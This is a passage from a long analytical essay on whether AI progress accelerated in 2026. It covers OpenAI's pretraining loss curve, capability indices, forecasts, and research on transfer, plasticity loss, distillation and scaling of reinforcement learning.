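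The last column suggests the opposite. Ord puts GPT-4.5's pretraining compute at ten times GPT-4's, and its loss on OpenAI's code was 0.876, worse than the prediction in every row. This crude comparison supports the employees who found the model disappointing in 2024, when it was still called Orion. The loss may be higher than predicted because the available text was too limited for a model of its size, because the exponent is lower for code than for web text, or because the two losses are not in quite the same units.

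Suppose instead that GPT-4.5 shows the true effect of compute on this measure. The implied exponent is then so small that going from 0.90 to 0.76 would take more than 25,000 times the compute, whatever floor is assumed. OpenAI cannot have added that much compute, so its methods or data must have improved a great deal in 2026, unless the measurement is wrong. This is the best evidence in the series that the curve changed, although it depends on one model and an outsider's estimate of its compute. It doesn't show whether the improvement shifted the curve or steepened it, because telling those apart would require several models trained by each method at known amounts of compute.

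### Why loss fell faster in 2026

In *gw's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, the pseudonymous gw (2026) offers a mundane explanation. In this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years but kept finding research improvements and acquiring chips. Once it solved its pretraining problems, it could apply the stored-up research and spare compute together. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model code-named Spud as two years of research coming to fruition, and Spud appeared around March 2026, close to the bend in METR's plot. gw places GPT-6.2 five or six months later, which is enough time for another large training run, as outsiders estimate that these take three or four months. gw does not claim to be certain of this account, but calls it the null hypothesis and criticises METR for leaving it out.

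The account is attractive mainly because it explains both the plateau and the fall. It also fits *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, the Transformer article that attributed the stall to a shortage of compute. But it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from research and how much from chips. That split matters for future progress because a company can buy more chips at a known price, but it can use up a backlog of ideas only once.

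AI-assisted research could also have sped up progress. METR attributes most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic to it, but nobody has published a comparable assessment of OpenAI. Ben Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that Pachocki thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to the discoveries.

The next few models should help to separate the two accounts. At 0.156 a year, loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.69 in five to six months, compared with more than three years at the earlier rate. If a backlog caused the steep fall, progress should slow again after a burst, whereas growing help from AI should keep the fall as steep or make it steeper. A continued steep fall would not be decisive, because OpenAI might also keep adding compute.

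#### Could the measurement be wrong?

Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's graph is an artefact of how the company measured loss. Mowshowitz, who reports the concern, thinks this unlikely but possible, partly because OpenAI admits that its sample of held-out code is small.

One possible cause is the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. OpenAI adopted a new one with GPT-4o in 2024, and Mowshowitz notes that the published losses may not correct for this. Loss is an average per token, so it rises if each token covers more text. If the new tokenizer fits 5% more code into each token, GPT-4's loss of 0.91 would be about 0.96 in the new units, and the improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 would be 0.08 instead of 0.034. That would bring GPT-4.5 closer to the predictions above and mean that pretraining improved more before 2026 than the graph suggests. But a change in 2024 cannot have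 caused a fall in 2026, so at most it makes the ratio of seven too high.

A company could also change its tokenizer again, or train its models to do something other than predict the next token. In either case, according to *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026), it would be unclear whether a change in loss reflects a change in ability. To show how loosely loss and ability can be connected, the paper describes a model that never produces the letter Z. The model could be extremely capable, but it would have infinite loss on any text that contains a Z.

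The small sample is a minor concern, because every model is tested on the same code. An unusually easy or difficult sample affects all of them, and luck alone is unlikely to make several new models in a row look much better. The kind of text is a bigger concern, because a developer who adds more code to the training data will lower the loss on code more than the loss on other text. Raschka mentions choosing how much code to include as an example of the unglamorous work that still improves pretraining. If OpenAI added more code in 2026, its graph would exaggerate the improvement in general prediction, though the models would still be better at programming. Losses on other kinds of text would show whether the improvement was general.

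OpenAI was already using this sort of test for GPT-4.5, so it did not adopt the test to make 2026 look good. According to a report by the software company Weights & Biases, the model's developers relied on loss on held-out internal code because models had seen too many of the public test questions during training.

Anthropic's figures are a partial check, since a fault in OpenAI's test would not affect them. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) describes a plot that runs from the first Claude to Anthropic's recent internal models. Techkoll reports that METR thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. METR suggests this is partly because OpenAI's loss was fairly flat before 2026 while Anthropic's kept falling. This supports gw's account, because if much of OpenAI's acceleration was catching up, a company that had not stalled should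 show a smaller break. But a backlog at OpenAI cannot explain why Anthropic sped up at all.

Each company measures loss on its own code and splits text into tokens in its own way, so a lower loss at one company doesn't mean a better model. Yearly falls in loss aren't directly comparable either. If one company's code were twice as hard to predict, its losses and yearly improvements might be about twice as large. The date of a bend and the ratio of the slopes before and after it can be compared, because they don't depend on the units.

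### The same loss with different scores

Anthropic's reply came from Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, who led the 2020 study that made scaling laws famous. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be at the end of pretraining. But he objects that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns to solve science problems, write code and act as an assistant.

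He supports this by comparing OpenAI's losses with scores on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. *Anthropic の研究* (2026), from the Japanese news site oaoage, gives the numbers.

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 predict code almost equally well, yet o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o on the index. For comparison, 20 points separate Claude 3.5 Sonnet from GPT-5 on the public version of the index. GPT-4.5 predicts code best of the four but scores 12 points lower than o3. Anthropic's models show a smaller difference of the same kind. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

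Anthropic produced the index and has an interest in the argument, but Epoch AI's public scores are consistent with it. Epoch gives a late version of GPT-4o a score of 129 and o3 a score of 147. By Mowshowitz's reading, GPT-5.5 has about the same loss as GPT-4.5, but Epoch gives GPT-5.5 a score of 159, over 20 points more than GPT-4.5's score on the closely related AECI.

Comparing GPT-4.5 with GPT-4o helps show how large these gains are. GPT-4.5's loss was 0.028 lower and its score was 10 points higher. If pretraining kept adding points at that rate, matching o3's 22-point advantage would have required loss to fall further, to about 0.84. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, but its released models did not reach that loss until 2026. This estimate is rough because it attributes all of GPT-4.5's gain to better pretraining and assumes that points rise in proportion to the fall in loss.

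These pairs are clear evidence that slow gains in loss don't imply slow gains in capability. For nearly three years, someone watching only OpenAI's loss would have concluded that the company had stopped making progress. Lourie, Cho and colleagues found that small models with equal loss perform about equally. That finding applies to models that differ only in pretraining, and it no longer holds once developers add different amounts of reinforcement learning.

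The pairs are weaker evidence about how much compute those gains took. Reinforcement learning takes compute, and so does the long reasoning that o1 and o3 produce before they answer. Pachocki notes that this reasoning does not reduce a model's loss, so its compute doesn't appear on the loss axis either. A plot of AECI against all the compute OpenAI used to train and run the models might still show steeply diminishing returns. The comparison rules out a fixed relation between loss and capability, but there could still be one between total compute and capability. How reinforcement learning itself scales is a separate question.

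### Two breaks at different times

A capability index captured progress between 2023 and 2025 that pretraining loss may have mostly missed. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tested eight descriptions of progress, ranging from a constant pace to growth that reaches infinity at a fixed date. The researchers fitted each description to earlier data, measured how well it predicted later models, and repeated the process as they added releases.

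They applied the method to ECI, METR's time horizons, an index of mathematics tests and a set of unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML. The first three showed strong evidence of acceleration. Separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started at a higher level and improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several smoothly accelerating curves predicted almost as well, so the exact rate could not be determined from the data.

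WeirdML showed no acceleration. It gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have not focused on such conditions in recent training. WeirdML also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change in trend would be hard to detect. Epoch adds that the other measures focus heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning works well. Progress in other fields may not have sped up as much.

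The industry-wide break may really have been a change at one company. In a late-2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that the pseudonymous nostalgebraist started in 2024, the author splits ECI by developer. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. No such change is visible for Anthropic until late 2025, when its own pace roughly doubled. The frontier seemed to speed up in 2024 because OpenAI was leading it. (The match is only approximate, since Epoch AI's list of record-setting models in 2025 also includes two of Google's Geminis.)

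On this reading, each company accelerated once, at a different date, rather than the whole frontier accelerating twice. nostalgebraist therefore asks why Anthropic's break should not have the same cause as OpenAI's, namely large-scale reinforcement learning, which Anthropic would have adopted later. Many people attribute Anthropic's break to AI agents speeding up research, but nobody had offered that explanation for the 2024 break, when agents were much weaker.

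Ord's picture of successive S-curves predicts one-off gains from new kinds of training, which should fade. A gain from AI doing research could instead grow with each better model.

METR had better data on this than any outsider. Ajeya Cotra, who had no part in producing METR's findings, summarises them in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). The doubling of speed at Anthropic was measured by comparing AECI scores from October 2025 to October 2026 with those of the year before. Several factors may have started the acceleration, but METR thinks AI's work is probably the main reason it has lasted. The reasons for that judgement are secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

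The part that METR could publish is open to dispute. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), by another LessWrong user, redraws the AECI graph with different sets of models. When the graph includes only the largest model family available at each date, the points fit a sudden jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, combined with a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. A jump from a bigger model is less remarkable than a lasting doubling of the speed of progress, but even this version shows some acceleration.

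Kaplan's figures are weak evidence against nostalgebraist's suggestion. Anthropic's Sonnet models gained 10 points between June 2024 and February 2025, or about 15 points a year, with almost no change in loss. Training after pretraining was therefore already raising scores well before the break. Reinforcement learning also cannot explain the slight acceleration in Anthropic's loss in 2026. Neither point rules out a later and much larger expansion of reinforcement learning.

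#### Why the indices missed the fall in loss

OpenAI's loss and its capability scores changed pace at different times. In 2024 and 2025, scores rose faster than before while loss stayed flat. In 2026, loss fell sharply, but METR found no matching break in ECI or in its own index, MCI (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, November 2026 update).

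Epoch's scores for individual models give the same impression for the start of the year. GPT-5.2, released four months after GPT-5, scored 3.75 points higher, a pace of about 11 points a year. GPT-5.5, released four and a half months after that, scored 4.9 points higher than GPT-5.2, or about 13 points a year. The uncertainty range for GPT-5.5's score is over 9 points wide, so the two rates are indistinguishable.

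On 5 December, three METR researchers proposed an explanation in a note that Techkoll summarises. A model's score depends on how well its base model predicts text and how much it gains from producing more tokens before it answers. The balance between the two has varied across OpenAI's models over time. ECI and MCI let models use as many tokens as are useful, so a model that gains more from extra tokens scores higher even if its base model's loss stays the same.

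This easily explains 2024 and 2025. The lack of acceleration in WeirdML fits too, if its limit on attempts leaves models less room to benefit from extra work. The explanation works for 2026 only if gains from token use slowed at about the same time as better pretraining suddenly began adding more to scores. Otherwise, the total would have sped up. Reinforcement learning may have been running into the limits that Ord expected, or OpenAI may not yet have given its new base models as much further training as the old ones. METR presents its idea as a hypothesis, and its notes go through less review than its reports.

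The indices might also have missed a real acceleration, because a benchmark that models have almost solved can register little further improvement. METR's own update says in its title that capabilities are getting harder to measure. A steady line on such an index is weak evidence that the fall in loss had no effect on capability, especially since Pachocki ties the lowest losses to research mathematics, which few benchmarks cover.

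### Forecasts and outcomes

Forecasts are a different kind of test because people made them before they knew the results. In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The general public and superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, did worst. AI experts did better but still underestimated progress. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

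The revenue forecast was one of the largest misses. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annual revenue by the end of 2026, and by Todd's count they had reached $100 billion by July. This counts against the sceptics' claim that better models might not be worth much more to anyone. It doesn't show increasing returns, because costs can grow faster than revenue.

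Todd was more bullish than most but still greatly underestimated progress on FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems. He predicted a best score of 32% by the end of 2026, and models reached 94% by September. Benchmark scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve, rising fastest in the middle, so a forecaster who is wrong about the timing by a year can be wrong about the score by 60 points. Todd's 62-point error therefore exaggerates how far he misjudged the models' underlying ability.

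The forecasts also don't distinguish a steeper curve from faster movement along the old one. Someone who correctly believed in Ord's shallow power law would have predicted too little progress if they underestimated how much companies would spend or did not foresee reinforcement learning. The record counts against people who expected a slowdown by now, including many who took the 2024 reports about Orion to mean that rapid progress was over, but not against Ord, who expected a slowdown only from 2027.

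## Whether further training builds on what a model has learned

Controlled experiments can measure how much a model gains from earlier training, though on a smaller scale than frontier models. Published losses and benchmark scores don't show how much one frontier model gained from an earlier one. In these experiments, researchers train a model, train it further on something else, and compare it with a model that started the second stage from random weights. If learning accumulates in the weights, the first stage should reduce the training needed in the second, and that advantage should last as training continues.

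### Pretraining as extra data

Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, measured the saving in units of data. They trained transformers to predict Python code, some from scratch and some after pretraining on ordinary text. For each pretrained model, they estimated how much more Python a model of the same size would have needed to reach the same loss from scratch. When Python was scarce, this "effective data transferred" followed a power law:

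T = k · F^0.18 · N^0.38

T is the amount of data transferred and F is the amount of Python used for fine-tuning (further training on a specific dataset), both measured in characters. N is the number of parameters. In one example, a model was fine-tuned on 300,000 characters of Python, and its pretraining was worth about 1,000 times that much Python.

The benefit shrinks as more real data becomes available. Ten times the Python raises T by a factor of only 1.5, so the ratio of transferred to real data falls by a factor of 6.6. Replacing half the pretraining text with code in other programming languages raised k elevenfold but lowered the exponent on F from 0.18 to about 0.10, so the benefit started larger but shrank faster relative to the real data.

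Pretraining could even hurt performance when there was plenty of Python to train on. Models with a million parameters did better when trained from scratch once they had more than about 100 million characters of Python. The team called this ossification, because pretraining seemed to make the weights harder to adapt. They did not test whether better training settings would fix it, and they thought large models might behave differently.

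*An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) proposes a limit on what pretraining can contribute:

L = E + (A · P^(−a) + G) · F^(−b)

P is the amount of pretraining, F is the amount of fine-tuning data, and G is the "transfer gap". Even unlimited pretraining would not reduce G, and only more fine-tuning data could reduce its effect on the loss.

### Training a model in two stages

Hernandez's group left out the compute used for pretraining, which is reasonable if somebody else has already done the pretraining. A developer who plans to keep improving one model has to count the compute for both stages. Liew and Kato (2025), in *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling*, counted both in more than 450 training runs.

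Researchers first trained models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters on general web text. In some experiments, they then continued pretraining the same models on code or mathematics. In others, they enlarged the models and trained them on more web text, either widening each layer or stacking, which copies the existing layers and places the copies on top.

If learning simply added up, a token would count equally in either stage, and loss would depend only on the total, D₁ + D₂. Liew and Kato found that a different equation fitted far better:

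L = E + A · D₁^(−p) · D₂^(−(q − r · ln D₁))

D₁ and D₂ are the numbers of tokens in the first and second stages. The constant r links the two stages, and setting it to zero makes their effects independent. The table gives each equation's typical error in predicting the loss, for a base model with 100 million parameters.

| Second stage | Adding the tokens | Multiplying, r = 0 | Multiplying, r fitted |
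|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 0.021 | 0.0021 | 0.0016 |
| Mathematics | 0.024 | 0.0031 | 0.0017 |
| Widened model | 0.032 | 0.0048 | 0.0028 |
| Stacked model | 0.025 | 0.0078 | 0.0028 |

Token counts from two stages of training can't be added together when a model moves from web text to code or mathematics, because web text is an imperfect substitute for either. They also can't be added when the model is enlarged between stages, because the first-stage tokens trained a smaller network.

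In the fitted equation, a longer first stage lowers the loss at the start of the second stage but also reduces the exponent on D₂, so later data helps less. For stacked models, the fit across sizes puts q at 0.119 and r at 0.003. After 10 billion first-stage tokens, multiplying the second-stage data by ten removes about 11% of the loss that more data could remove. After a trillion, which is well beyond the range of the experiments, it would remove 8%. For a model trained from scratch, ten times as much data removes 19%.

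In the largest stacked models, which grew from 0.5 billion to 1 billion parameters, the advantage of a longer first stage shrank as the second stage continued. After 148 billion second-stage tokens, a model with a first stage of 74 billion tokens had a loss 0.008 lower than one with a first stage of 9 billion. After 258 billion, the difference was 0.004. At around 148 billion second-stage tokens, lengthening the first stage reduced the loss by only about half as much as spending the same compute on the second stage.

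The equation predicts that the curves eventually cross, after which the less-trained base gives the better result. Liew and Kato looked for this crossing by training a small stacked model on up to about 2,000 tokens per parameter, but random differences between runs were too large to tell whether it occurred. They have therefore shown that the head start shrinks, but not that it becomes a disadvantage.

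Training a new model from scratch can still give a better result than building on an existing one. On the fitted curves, a new 1-billion-parameter model eventually overtakes a stacked one given the same number of second-stage tokens, even if the stacked model's first-stage training isn't counted. Liew and Kato extrapolate that when a 100-billion-parameter model doubles in size, the first stage stops helping at about 13 trillion tokens per stage. By their approximate formula, the threshold for a trillion-parameter model is roughly 3 trillion, far below the 20 trillion recommended under Chinchilla's ratio. These forecasts are for models hundreds or thousands of times larger than any they trained.

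Lu's formula for long-run progress assumes that a developer can train the same model for a decade without losing any of the benefit of earlier training. That is reasonable while the model and the training text stay the same, because the decade is then one long training run. But a model of fixed size can improve only so far, so a developer with a growing budget eventually has to enlarge it, and the tokens used to train the smaller model then no longer count in full toward the larger one's training. Starting from the smaller model still saves compute at first. If the two-stage pattern continues over many rounds, which Liew and Kato did not test, each round will save less than the one before, until training a new model from scratch takes less compute.

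The cause is uncertain. Heavily trained models had larger gradients, which the optimiser uses to update the weights, at the start of the second stage. This suggests that the models had become unusually sensitive to changes in their weights. Neither the usual methods of controlling large gradients nor drawing a quarter of the second-stage data from the first-stage text prevented the problem.

### Losing the ability to learn

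A network that keeps training can forget old skills. It can also become worse at learning new ones, which researchers call loss of plasticity. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, looked for this problem in transformers with 5 million to 314 million parameters. They trained each model on English, Chinese, French, Japanese, Spanish, German, Portuguese and Russian in turn, with 5 billion tokens of each, and repeated the cycle up to 48 times. After every cycle they trained a copy on Vietnamese, recorded how quickly its loss fell, and discarded it.

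Training on other languages at first helped models learn Vietnamese, especially larger models, but every model eventually got slower at learning it. The decline began right after the first cycle for the two smallest models and after the seventh for one with 83 million parameters. The training time before the decline grew with model size as a power law with an exponent of 0.83, so a model ten times larger can train about 6.7 times as long.

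The law, when extrapolated, predicts a decline after 1.8 trillion tokens for a model with 1 billion parameters and after about 9 trillion for one with 7 billion. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues point out that this agrees with a 2025 study by Springer and colleagues, which found that 1-billion-parameter models became harder to fine-tune after more than 2 trillion tokens of pretraining, while 7-billion-parameter models showed no consistent effect at 2 trillion. For a trillion-parameter model, the law predicts a decline after about 540 trillion tokens. If the law holds at that scale, plasticity loss is unlikely to matter for the largest models in a single training run, but it could matter for a model meant to keep learning for years.

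The decline also appeared in three small models trained on all eight languages mixed together, so abrupt changes of subject aren't the only cause. The team found several signs of damage but no single explanation. In the 53-million-parameter model, more than 95% of the units in one layer had become almost inactive. But the number of inactive units did not keep increasing in the 12-million-parameter model, which declined the most.

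Possible remedies include stronger limits on the size of the weights and continual backprop, which periodically resets units that have become inactive and is the method behind Sutton's claim that forgetting is curable. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues discuss these remedies but did not test them. *FIRE* (2026) describes a gentler kind of reset and reports that it restored some of the model's ability to learn during continued pretraining while preserving what the model knew. Resetting all the weights did not work, because the loss of knowledge outweighed the gain in ability to learn. An effective remedy therefore has to be selective. *FIRE* does not show that such a remedy can be applied repeatedly to a frontier model.

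How much a model forgets depends on how it is trained. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B on mathematics. After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate worked solutions, Gemma was worse at every kind of task outside mathematics. Qwen got worse at many but improved on some tests of knowledge and planning, perhaps because a larger Qwen model had written the solutions. After reinforcement learning, the losses were less widespread, but one model often improved on a test where the other got worse.

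According to Cheng and colleagues, the difference arises because imitation reinforces only the demonstrated way of solving a problem, while reinforcement learning can reinforce any way that works, including those the model already tends to use. *Knowledge is Not Enough* (2026) also cites earlier evidence that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting. But the paper notes that the model has to generate fresh attempts during training, so repeating reinforcement learning whenever knowledge needs updating takes a lot of computation.

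### Passing learning to another model

A developer can use an old network to teach a new one instead of retraining it. In distillation, a student model learns to match the probabilities that a teacher model assigns to every possible next token, not just which token came next. If the teacher assigns 60% to "cat" and 30% to "dog", the student learns about both words from a single example.

In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) measured when distillation, which trains a student model to match a teacher model's predictions, saves compute. They trained students and teachers with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens. The teacher's size and training affected the student only through the teacher's loss. A better teacher helped up to a point, but one too far ahead made the student worse, because the student could not match its predictions.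 Some students outperformed their teachers.

Distillation used compute more efficiently than training the student directly when the teacher already existed or would have other uses, and when the student's training stayed below a compute threshold that rises with the student's size. If a developer had to train a teacher for just one student, direct training was always better. With enough data or compute, direct training also caught up with distillation, even when the compute used to train the teacher wasn't counted.

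Distillation therefore reduces the compute a model needs early in training but gives it no lasting advantage. A company that wants several cheap models saves the most, because it can use one expensive teacher to train them all. A company training the most capable model yet saves less, because it has no stronger teacher to learn from and will probably use enough compute for direct training to match distillation.

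### The ceiling on reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning (RL) depends on earlier learning even more than distillation does. A model that solves none of its practice problems receives no rewards, so developers start from a pretrained base that succeeds some of the time. OpenAI used RL to produce models with very different benchmark scores from bases with nearly equal pretraining losses.

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, studied how these gains grow with compute. In experiments that used over 400,000 hours of GPU time, mostly on a model with 8 billion parameters, they trained on mathematics problems with answers a program could check. They measured the share of attempts that succeeded on 1,000 similar problems held out from training. Success followed an S-shaped curve:

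R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

C is the RL compute, R is the success rate and R₀ is its starting value. A is the ceiling that the success rate approaches as compute increases. M is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain. B sets how steeply the curve rises, so the team uses it as a measure of efficiency.

When B is 2, close to its value for the paper's best method, going from 10% to 90% of the possible gain takes nine times as much compute. Near the ceiling, halving the remaining gap takes only about 1.4 times as much compute, whereas halving excess loss in pretraining takes about 49 times as much under the re-fitted Chinchilla law. RL therefore gives much better returns than pretraining until there is almost nothing left to gain.

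The team fitted the curve to the first half of a 100,000 GPU-hour run and accurately predicted the second half. They also tested which choices changed the ceiling and which changed only how quickly a model approached it.

| Change | Ceiling | Speed of approach |
|---|---|---|
| Generating new attempts without waiting for each update | About the same | Much faster |
| Newer formulas for turning rewards into updates (CISPO, GSPO) | Much higher than with the older DAPO | CISPO is also faster |
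| More precise arithmetic in the last layer | 0.61, up from 0.52 | Not always faster |
| Reasoning of up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 | Higher | Slower at first |
| Larger batches of problems | Higher | Slower at first |
| A larger base model | Much higher | Faster |

These effects depend on the rest of the method. When the team combined the best choices into one recipe, ScaleRL, and then reversed them one at a time, the ceiling barely changed and most of the differences were in efficiency. More precise arithmetic, which had helped a lot on its own, made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model once the other improvements were in place. Some of the early gains in the ceiling therefore probably came from fixing unstable training.

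The best evidence of accumulation here is that the larger base model surpassed the smaller one's final performance with a sixth of the RL compute, so better pretraining reduced the compute needed for later learning. The comparison leaves out the compute used to pretrain the larger model. Khatri and colleagues also note that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a well-known reasoning model, used only 3.75% as much compute for RL as for pretraining, so even a large reduction in RL compute could be small compared with the compute needed to pretrain a better base model.

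The ceiling applies to one base model and one set of problems, and a developer can change both. The ceiling fits Ord's view that each kind of scaling has its own S-curve, but other experiments don't always find one. Cheng and colleagues fitted both an S-curve and a line that keeps rising with the logarithm of compute to each of two training runs. The two fits were almost indistinguishable, so the team extended training to nearly twice the original compute. The run on mathematics alone stayed closer to the rising line, while the run that also included programming levelled off. Forecasts were accurate for mathematics but less so for programming and planning.

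### New skills or more reliable ones

Researchers disagree about whether RL teaches a model new skills or only makes it more reliable at things it can already do occasionally. The answer affects how long RL can keep improving the model. If RL only improves reliability, its gains end when the model succeeds at those things every time, and further progress has to come from a better base model. If RL teaches new skills, each round of training could prepare the model for the next.

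Researchers usually test this by giving a model many attempts at each problem. Pass@1 is the share of problems it solves in one attempt, and pass@256 is the share it solves at least once in 256 attempts. According to Cheng and colleagues, Yue and colleagues found in 2025 that RL raised a model's pass@1 but could leave it solving fewer problems than its base model when both had many attempts. This suggested that RL favors some good solutions the base model could already find and loses others.

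Some 2026 results support that reading. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got wrong before RL and right afterwards. The base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts each, and on average nearly a quarter of its attempts succeeded. Much of the gain from short training came from putting answers in the expected format, although 2,000 further steps raised accuracy from 30% to 41% with formatting errors ignored. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) finds that RL changed a model's final outputs but not how it represented arithmetic errors internally.

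*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) points out that the lost solutions matter in practice, because problems a model solves only occasionally are where repeated attempts or a search are worth the extra computation. A model that can no longer solve these problems is less useful in a system that can try many answers and check each one, even if its first answer has improved. The evidence comes from one family of models and two mathematics benchmarks.

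However, a fall in pass@256 doesn't prove that a model learned nothing new, as *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) explains. RL typically tries each training problem about eight times. If one attempt in eight succeeds, the model would almost certainly succeed at least once in 256, so more practice on that problem can't raise pass@256. It can still make the model abandon alternative methods that it needs for other problems. Most practice is on problems the model can already solve this often, so pass@256 can fall even while the model learns to solve some problems for the first time.

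Chen's group found both effects. Between the fifth and twentieth passes through the training problems, pass@1 on two hard benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. The model learned to solve some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number. When the team trained only on problems with no successes in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. This is good evidence that ordinary RL achieves less than it could, and that its narrowing effect depends partly on which problems developers choose.

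Many attempts also give a weak model more chances to guess the right answer. Answers on AIME, a common test in these studies, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. Cheng and colleagues cite work showing that the comparison between base and RL models can change when researchers check the reasoning as well as the answer.

In Cheng's own results, RL often lowered pass@1024 in mathematics, but on BoxNet, a puzzle the base model rarely solved, it raised pass@1 from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. Across 240 questions, the average number of methods Qwen used per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after RL, yet 12.7% of its answers used a method that was absent from the base model's 16 attempts at the same question. On one programming problem, all 16 base answers compared every pair of items, while 11 of the 16 RL answers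 used a faster binary search.

The model may already have had those methods. If the base model uses a method 1% of the time, there is an 85% chance that it won't appear in any of 16 attempts. Cheng and colleagues prove that changing how often a model chooses its existing methods is enough to raise or lower its success over many attempts. So wider coverage alone can't settle the dispute.

Studies of models' internals have not settled whether further training builds on what a model has learned either. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 internal features linked to reasoning that were undetectable early in RL and clearly present by the end, and interprets them as behaviours that RL built from scratch. This conflicts with the finding that RL left a model's internal representation of arithmetic errors unchanged. However, the two papers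 measured different things, and the 13 features may have existed early in RL but been too weak to detect.

The clearest gains came when researchers gave the model outside help. A common form of RL rewards each attempt at a problem relative to the average of its group, so the model learns nothing from a problem if every attempt fails. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, addressed this by finding problems at the edge of a model's ability and teaching it 20 worked solutions before each of three rounds of RL. Across five models, this raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the base, whereas ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) likewise cites a finding that distillation from a stronger teacher expands the range of problems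 a model can solve.

These results fit accumulation better than either extreme in the dispute. Cai's models learned something from a few examples, practised it, and moved on to harder problems. But a teacher supplied the examples, so the experiment does not show that a model can keep improving on its own. The survey describes a growing consensus that RL mostly sharpens skills a model already uses successfully and may produce new behaviour near the limit of its ability. On that view, RL can extend a base model's abilities a little at a time if someone keeps supplying problems of the right difficulty.

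The distinction between reliability and new skill also matters less for long tasks, where errors compound. A base model that gets each step right half the time completes a 20-step task about once in a million attempts. If RL raises its accuracy to 95% per step, it completes the task 36% of the time. The model can then do a job it almost always failed at before, even though it has learned no new step.

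Even when RL teaches a model a skill, that skill may not transfer to other tasks. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) reports that a model can learn the intended way of solving its training problems and then fall back on a brittle alternative in an unfamiliar domain. It also cites more encouraging results, including models that learned to combine operations on strings of letters and models that improved at reasoning tests after practising on games. Accumulation depends on this kind of transfer, because a skill that works only on its training problems doesn't reduce the training needed for the next task.

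## Whether skills stored outside the model keep adding up

An agent can also improve while its weights stay fixed. It attempts a task, checks the result, saves the procedure that worked and looks it up for similar tasks. If a new procedure can call an old one, the agent builds on its earlier work instead of repeating it. Storing skills this way avoids the forgetting that further training can cause, but only if the agent saves correct procedures and can find and adapt them later.

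Voyager, which Guanzhi Wang and colleagues built in 2023, is a well-known early example. It played the video game Minecraft by having GPT-4 write short programs that controlled the character. GPT-4 revised each program using the errors and results the game returned, and a separate call to GPT-4 judged whether the program had done its job. Voyager saved each successful program with a description. When it faced a new goal, it searched those descriptions and gave GPT-4 the closest matches to build on. A program for making a stone pickaxe, for instance, could call an earlier one for gathering wood. Minecraft suits this method unusually well because its rules stay the same and an agent can quickly see whether a program worked.

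Agents for programming and office work now use a similar method. In the format Anthropic introduced in 2025, a skill is a folder of written instructions, sometimes with scripts and reference files. The agent first sees only each skill's name and description, then opens the rest if it judges the skill useful. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SkillsBench*, counted about two million entries in public skill collections. Saving a skill evidently takes little effort, but it is harder to establish whether saved skills keep making later work easier.

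### A day's work on one task

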